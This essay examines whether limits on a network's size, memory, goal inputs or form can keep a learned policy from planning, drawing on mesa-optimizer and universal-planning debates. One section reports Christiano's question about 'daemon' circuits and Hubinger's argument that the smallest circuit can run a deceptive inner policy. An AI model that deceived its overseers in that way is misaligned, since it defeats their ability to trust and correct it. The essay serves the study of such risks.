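A limit on size may create the same pressure, because training has to get as much performance as possible from few weights. But Hubinger and colleagues also expect larger networks to be more likely to contain an optimizer, since a larger hypothesis class includes more algorithms. Shrinking a network could therefore encourage planning, but only until the network is too small to hold a planner.

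*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) objects that a program's length doesn't reflect its running time. The shortest sorting program is probably one that shuffles a list at random until it is in order, which takes 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a computation with a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory, rather than minimizing program length. A search would use steps and memory that could go to better heuristics. The post makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes. It also defines search as evaluating many candidates before returning the best, so its argument doesn't apply to lookahead that never lists candidates.

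Experiments on trained networks give mixed evidence. The Sokoban network plans with a small set of kernels that it reuses on every square, which fits the compression argument. But among the Qwen language models, the two smallest never prepared for a noun that needed "an", while the largest usually did. Neither result isolates the effect of size. Larger language models, for instance, are also more capable in general.

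### Does the smallest circuit plan?

Hubinger and colleagues expect that penalizing running time would discourage search, because training would then work out more heuristics in advance. They conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had similarly asked in *Open question* (2018) whether the smallest circuit for a problem could be a "daemon", an agent that solves the problem only to further its own goals. He suspected that it couldn't, because such an agent has to work out that solving the problem serves its goals, and a circuit that skipped this reasoning would be smaller. One obstacle to a proof is that the agent's computation might be scrambled, as in encryption, so that no efficient procedure could find the part to cut out.

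Hubinger replied in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the smallest circuit could be harmful. His argument has three steps:

1. Suppose that for some family of tasks, the smallest circuit that does well enough is one that learns. It looks for a policy that fits the examples in its input, then runs that policy.
2. Suppose that on one of these tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive. Selecting the outer circuit for its size doesn't prevent this, because the circuit may select its inner policies by some other standard.
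3. Combine the whole family into one large task. The smallest circuit for the large task is the same circuit, so it behaves deceptively on some inputs.

A reader doubted the first step, since the smallest circuit could store the results of learning instead of doing the learning. Hubinger answered that stored results take up more room with every added task, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. The reader agreed that a lookup table would eventually lose, but still expected a combination of good heuristics to beat a search.

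Another reader noticed that the proof doesn't depend on what deception is, so it would work for other properties, including planning. If the smallest circuit for some family of tasks plans when solving one of them, there is a single task whose smallest circuit plans.

In the tree with eight leaves worth 0 or 1, minimizing size removes part of the planning. Either turn is correct when both halves contain a 1 or neither does, so a circuit smaller than the seven-gate one can go left whenever the left half contains a 1 and right otherwise. That check takes three two-input gates, which is the minimum because any correct circuit has to read every leaf of at least one half. This smaller circuit doesn't compare the two turns, but it still computes whether a left turn can reach a 1.

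### A stored reaction for every situation

An engineer could also try to avoid run-time planning by storing the right action for every situation. In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed giving robots *universal plans* of this kind. He described a baby who knocks over the blocks a robot is stacking. A robot with a stored reaction to every arrangement could continue from whatever the baby left.

Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, argued that almost all universal plans are too large to store. Suppose a robot has $n$ on-off sensors and $a$ on-off actuators. It can face $2^n$ situations and respond to each in $2^a$ ways, so there are

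$$(2^a)^{2^n}$$

possible plans. To describe a circuit of $g$ two-input gates, one has to pick one of 16 types for each gate and choose which of the $g+n$ available signals feeds each gate input and each actuator. That allows at most

$$16^g\,(g+n)^{2g+a}$$

circuits. Most plans can have a circuit of this size only if the second number is about as large as the first, which requires $g$ to grow exponentially with $n$. For a robot with one actuator, the formulas give these minimum sizes:

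| Sensors | Situations | Gates that most universal plans need, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 63 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 31,000 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 20 million |

In his reply, *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) pointed out that the same argument would prove vision impossible, because an arbitrary function of an image's pixels also needs an exponentially large circuit. But neither vision nor a useful policy is an arbitrary function. Schoppers also defended his plans in *AI Magazine* 10(4) (1989), which printed the whole exchange.

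Ginsberg's test case was a robot that has to stack nine blocks to spell "fruitcake". There are more than $9! = 362{,}880$ arrangements to prepare for. Chapman answered with Blockhead, a program he wrote in one day. It copies any stack of labelled blocks, and he demonstrated it on a problem with 45 blocks and about $10^{56}$ arrangements. Blockhead has no world model, and its central circuit has only 152 gates. It finds the bottom block of the stack to copy, looks for another block with the same label, moves anything on top of that block to the table, puts the block in place, and goes on to the next label.

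The 152 gates don't include Blockhead's visual system, which can find a block with a given label and keeps five markers on the scene. The markers also serve as memory by recording the program's progress. Ginsberg had criticized an earlier solution for relying on sensors made for the puzzle, including one that detected how much of "fruitcake" was finished. Chapman's visual operations are more general, but they still help keep his policy compact.

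The routine also depends on the robot always being able to put an unwanted block on the table. Jonsson and Backstrom, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), cite a proof by Bart Selman that, under a standard conjecture, no small and fast universal plan can always reach certain block-stacking goals in the fewest moves. For other planning problems, they prove that no such plan can always reach the goal at all. Here "small" and "fast" mean that a plan's size and running time grow no faster than a power of the length of the problem's description.

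The proof turns logical formulas into planning problems. The starting state encodes a formula with $n$ variables. The actions set each variable to true or false and mark the clauses this satisfies, and the goal is to mark every clause. Any solution takes at most $8n^3+2n$ steps, so running a small, fast universal plan would quickly show whether the formula can be true. Most computer scientists believe that no small circuits can do this for all formulas.

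The theorem covers every small and fast policy, including those that plan. Jonsson and Backstrom also show that either limit is easy to meet without the other. An enormous policy can store the best action for every state, and a short but slow program can search for a shortest plan at every step. Limiting size but not running time therefore still allows policies that plan.

Ginsberg didn't deny that an agent can prepare for every reasonably likely situation. But he wrote that when something unlikely happens, the agent must either make a new plan or accept the limits its designers set. An engineer who rules out planning chooses those limits deliberately.

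### Planning without memory

The slow program stores nothing between steps. It finds a complete plan, takes the first action, discards the rest, and starts again from the new state. So without memory between steps, a policy can't carry a plan forward, but it can still compute a new one at each step.

An agent that discards its plan after each action may never reach its goal, even if every plan it makes is valid. In an example adapted from Jonsson and Backstrom, an agent wants to open a door that has a lamp beside it. When the lamp is on, its planner returns "switch the lamp off, then open the door". When the lamp is off, it returns "switch the lamp on, then open the door". Either plan works if the agent carries it out in full, but if the agent replans after every action, it switches the lamp on and off forever. Jonsson and Backstrom avoid this by requiring a shortest plan every time, so that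 each action brings the goal one step closer. A planner without memory therefore has to be more selective about which valid plans it returns than one with memory.

A policy without memory has to fit all the computation for an action into one forward pass. Hubinger and colleagues expect memory to make learned optimizers more likely because it lets them save intermediate results and continue later. The one-pass limit may be one reason the feedforward Sokoban network solved fewer levels than the recurrent one.

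The loss can be worse if the current observation leaves out relevant information. In the simplified two-step task, an agent has to infer from past rewards which state is currently the good one. A policy without memory can't do that, so it gets a reward on only 50% of trials, fewer than either the planner or the model-free learner. Banning memory would therefore prevent both planners and heuristics from benefiting from experience.

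An agent can also store its plan outside itself. If the courier chalks an arrow at each junction after studying her map, she can forget the map and still follow the route. A policy with no internal state could do the same in any world it can mark.

### Planning without a goal input

Retargetable search needs a goal as input, so removing that input prevents anyone from giving the network a new goal directly. It doesn't remove lookahead towards a fixed one. Suppose the first layer of a network receives an observation $x$ and a goal $g$ and computes

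$$\sigma(Ux + Wg + b),$$

where $U$ and $W$ are tables of weights and $b$ is a list of constants. For any particular goal $g_0$, a network without the goal input can use the constants $b' = b + Wg_0$ and compute exactly the same thing. If the original class contained a planner that accepts a thousand goals, the restricted class still contains a thousand planners with one goal each.

A fixed goal may be more worrying than one given as an input, because users can at least try to change what the network pursues by changing the input. If the goal is in the weights, they would have to retrain the network or find and edit the goal.

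Ordinary observations can also act as goals. Blockhead has no separate goal input, but it copies whichever stack is furthest right, so rearranging that stack changes what it builds. The Sokoban network gets its targets from the board, and a language model can take its goal from any sentence in its prompt. Preventing this would require removing every input that could affect what the policy pursues, and the policy needs many of those inputs to be useful.

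Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting the training tasks instead, for example by building many narrow systems rather than one general one. Training on narrow tasks is less likely to produce search, but the architecture can still represent the same policies.

### Can a capable agent do without a world model?

Planning needs a transition model, so an engineer might try to prevent it by keeping knowledge of the world out of the network. The theorem by Richens and colleagues limits how much can be kept out without making the agent less capable. It assumes a competent agent and a world with fixed transition probabilities and finitely many states, each reachable from every other. It assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training. Each sub-goal can require certain states or actions now, at the next step or eventually.

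A simplified example shows how the agent's choices reveal a transition probability. A robot picks up a cup with probability 0.7, and an outsider who wants to estimate that number asks it to try ten times. The robot can succeed in two ways. It can raise its left arm first and then pick up the cup at most $k$ times, or raise its right arm first and then do so more than $k$ times. The outsider repeats the request with different values of $k$ and records which arm the robot raises.

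| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ pickups | Chance of more than $k$ | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right arm |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right arm |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left arm |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left arm |

A perfect robot switches arms at $k = 7$, which gives an estimate of 7/10. A robot that guarantees only half the best achievable chance of success might raise either arm when $k$ is 6 or 7, because the worse option is still more than half as good as the better one. It has to choose correctly when $k$ is 5 or 8, so the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8. With more attempts, the uncertain range becomes a smaller fraction of the total, which is why the error bound falls as the number of sub-goals grows.

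The bound is loose for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 1% and an agent handles 51 sub-goals without avoidable failures, the estimate of that probability can still be off by 2 percentage points, twice the probability itself. Such an agent could be highly competent without accurately modeling how often rare events happen.

Richens and colleagues also tested agents that didn't meet their conditions. They trained the agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of their method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of sub-goals the agent could handle with few failures on average.

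The theorem exempts agents that pursue only the next outcome, so an engineer could avoid the need for a world model by giving up goals that take several steps. But most of the tasks people want agents for take several steps. Blockhead handles only one kind of goal, so it isn't a counterexample to the theorem.

The robot example also shows why a policy can contain a world model without planning with it. The number 0.7 appears only when the outsider compares the robot's answers for different values of $k$, and the robot itself might never compute a probability. The theorem doesn't apply to a policy without a goal input, because nobody can give it such requests. That policy might still use a world model internally to pursue its one goal.

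### Linear policies and decision trees

A stricter limit applies to the form of the policy. A *linear policy* gives each action $a$ a weighted sum of the inputs and picks the action with the highest sum:

$$\pi(x) = \arg\max_a\, w_a \cdot x.$$

If a linear policy's input $x$ is the raw observation, the policy has nowhere to store the value of a future state, so it cannot look ahead, whatever its weights. This limit can lead to errors even in a tree with only four leaves, each worth 0 to 9. A linear policy that weights all leaf values equally takes the wrong first turn on 1,080 of the 10,000 possible combinations of values, even if the agent sees them all.

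A *decision tree* checks one input at a time, using each result to choose the next input, until it reaches an action. A limit on the number of checks can provably rule out planning. In the planning problem of depth 5, with 32 leaves worth 0 or 1, a decision tree that has found only 0s must check all 16 leaves of one half to guarantee a correct turn. Otherwise, the half it turns away from could contain the only 1. So no decision tree limited to ten checks is always right.

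How much this limit hurts performance depends on how the endpoint values are distributed. Suppose the decision tree checks ten endpoints on the left, goes left if it finds a 1, and otherwise goes right. On random patterns it fails about once in 68 million. If exactly one endpoint is worth 1, it fails for 6 of the 32 possible positions, or 19%. This policy also resembles the serial search, since it inspects endpoints one after another until it finds a 1, so keeping a decision tree short rules out long computations but not the beginning of a search.

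Engineers can produce such trees by *distillation*, training a simple policy to imitate a complicated one. VIPER, a method from 2018, runs the tree and records which states it reaches. It then labels those states with the action the original network rates best and retrains the tree, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm. The resulting tree is easier to inspect and verify than the network.

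A decision tree distilled from a planner may reproduce the planner's choices without its computation. Jonsson and Backstrom construct an extreme case by taking a planner's first action in every state and arranging these actions in a balanced tree. With 30 true-or-false conditions, the tree needs only 30 checks to choose an action, but it can have over a billion endpoints. It acts exactly as the planner would without predicting the result of any action, because the planner made those predictions beforehand.

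A small tree has to leave out most of those endpoints. If an engineer distilled the map-reading courier's choices on ordinary days into such a tree, a few rules such as "at the church, turn left" might match them perfectly. If the bridge closed, she would take another route, but a rider following the tree would end up at the barrier. A high score against the original policy therefore shows that the tree matches the policy's choices in the tested situations, but the effects of what it leaves out may appear only in others.

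What each of these limits on form rules out also depends on what counts as the policy's input. Ginsberg noted that in one proposed robot design, the part that processes the sensors could do the planning and pass on a signal such as "Take action 1 now". The policy that receives this signal could then be a single wire. Likewise, a linear policy that takes the last layer of a deep network as input may be receiving a plan made by earlier layers. A limit can exclude planning only if it covers everything between the sensors and the action.
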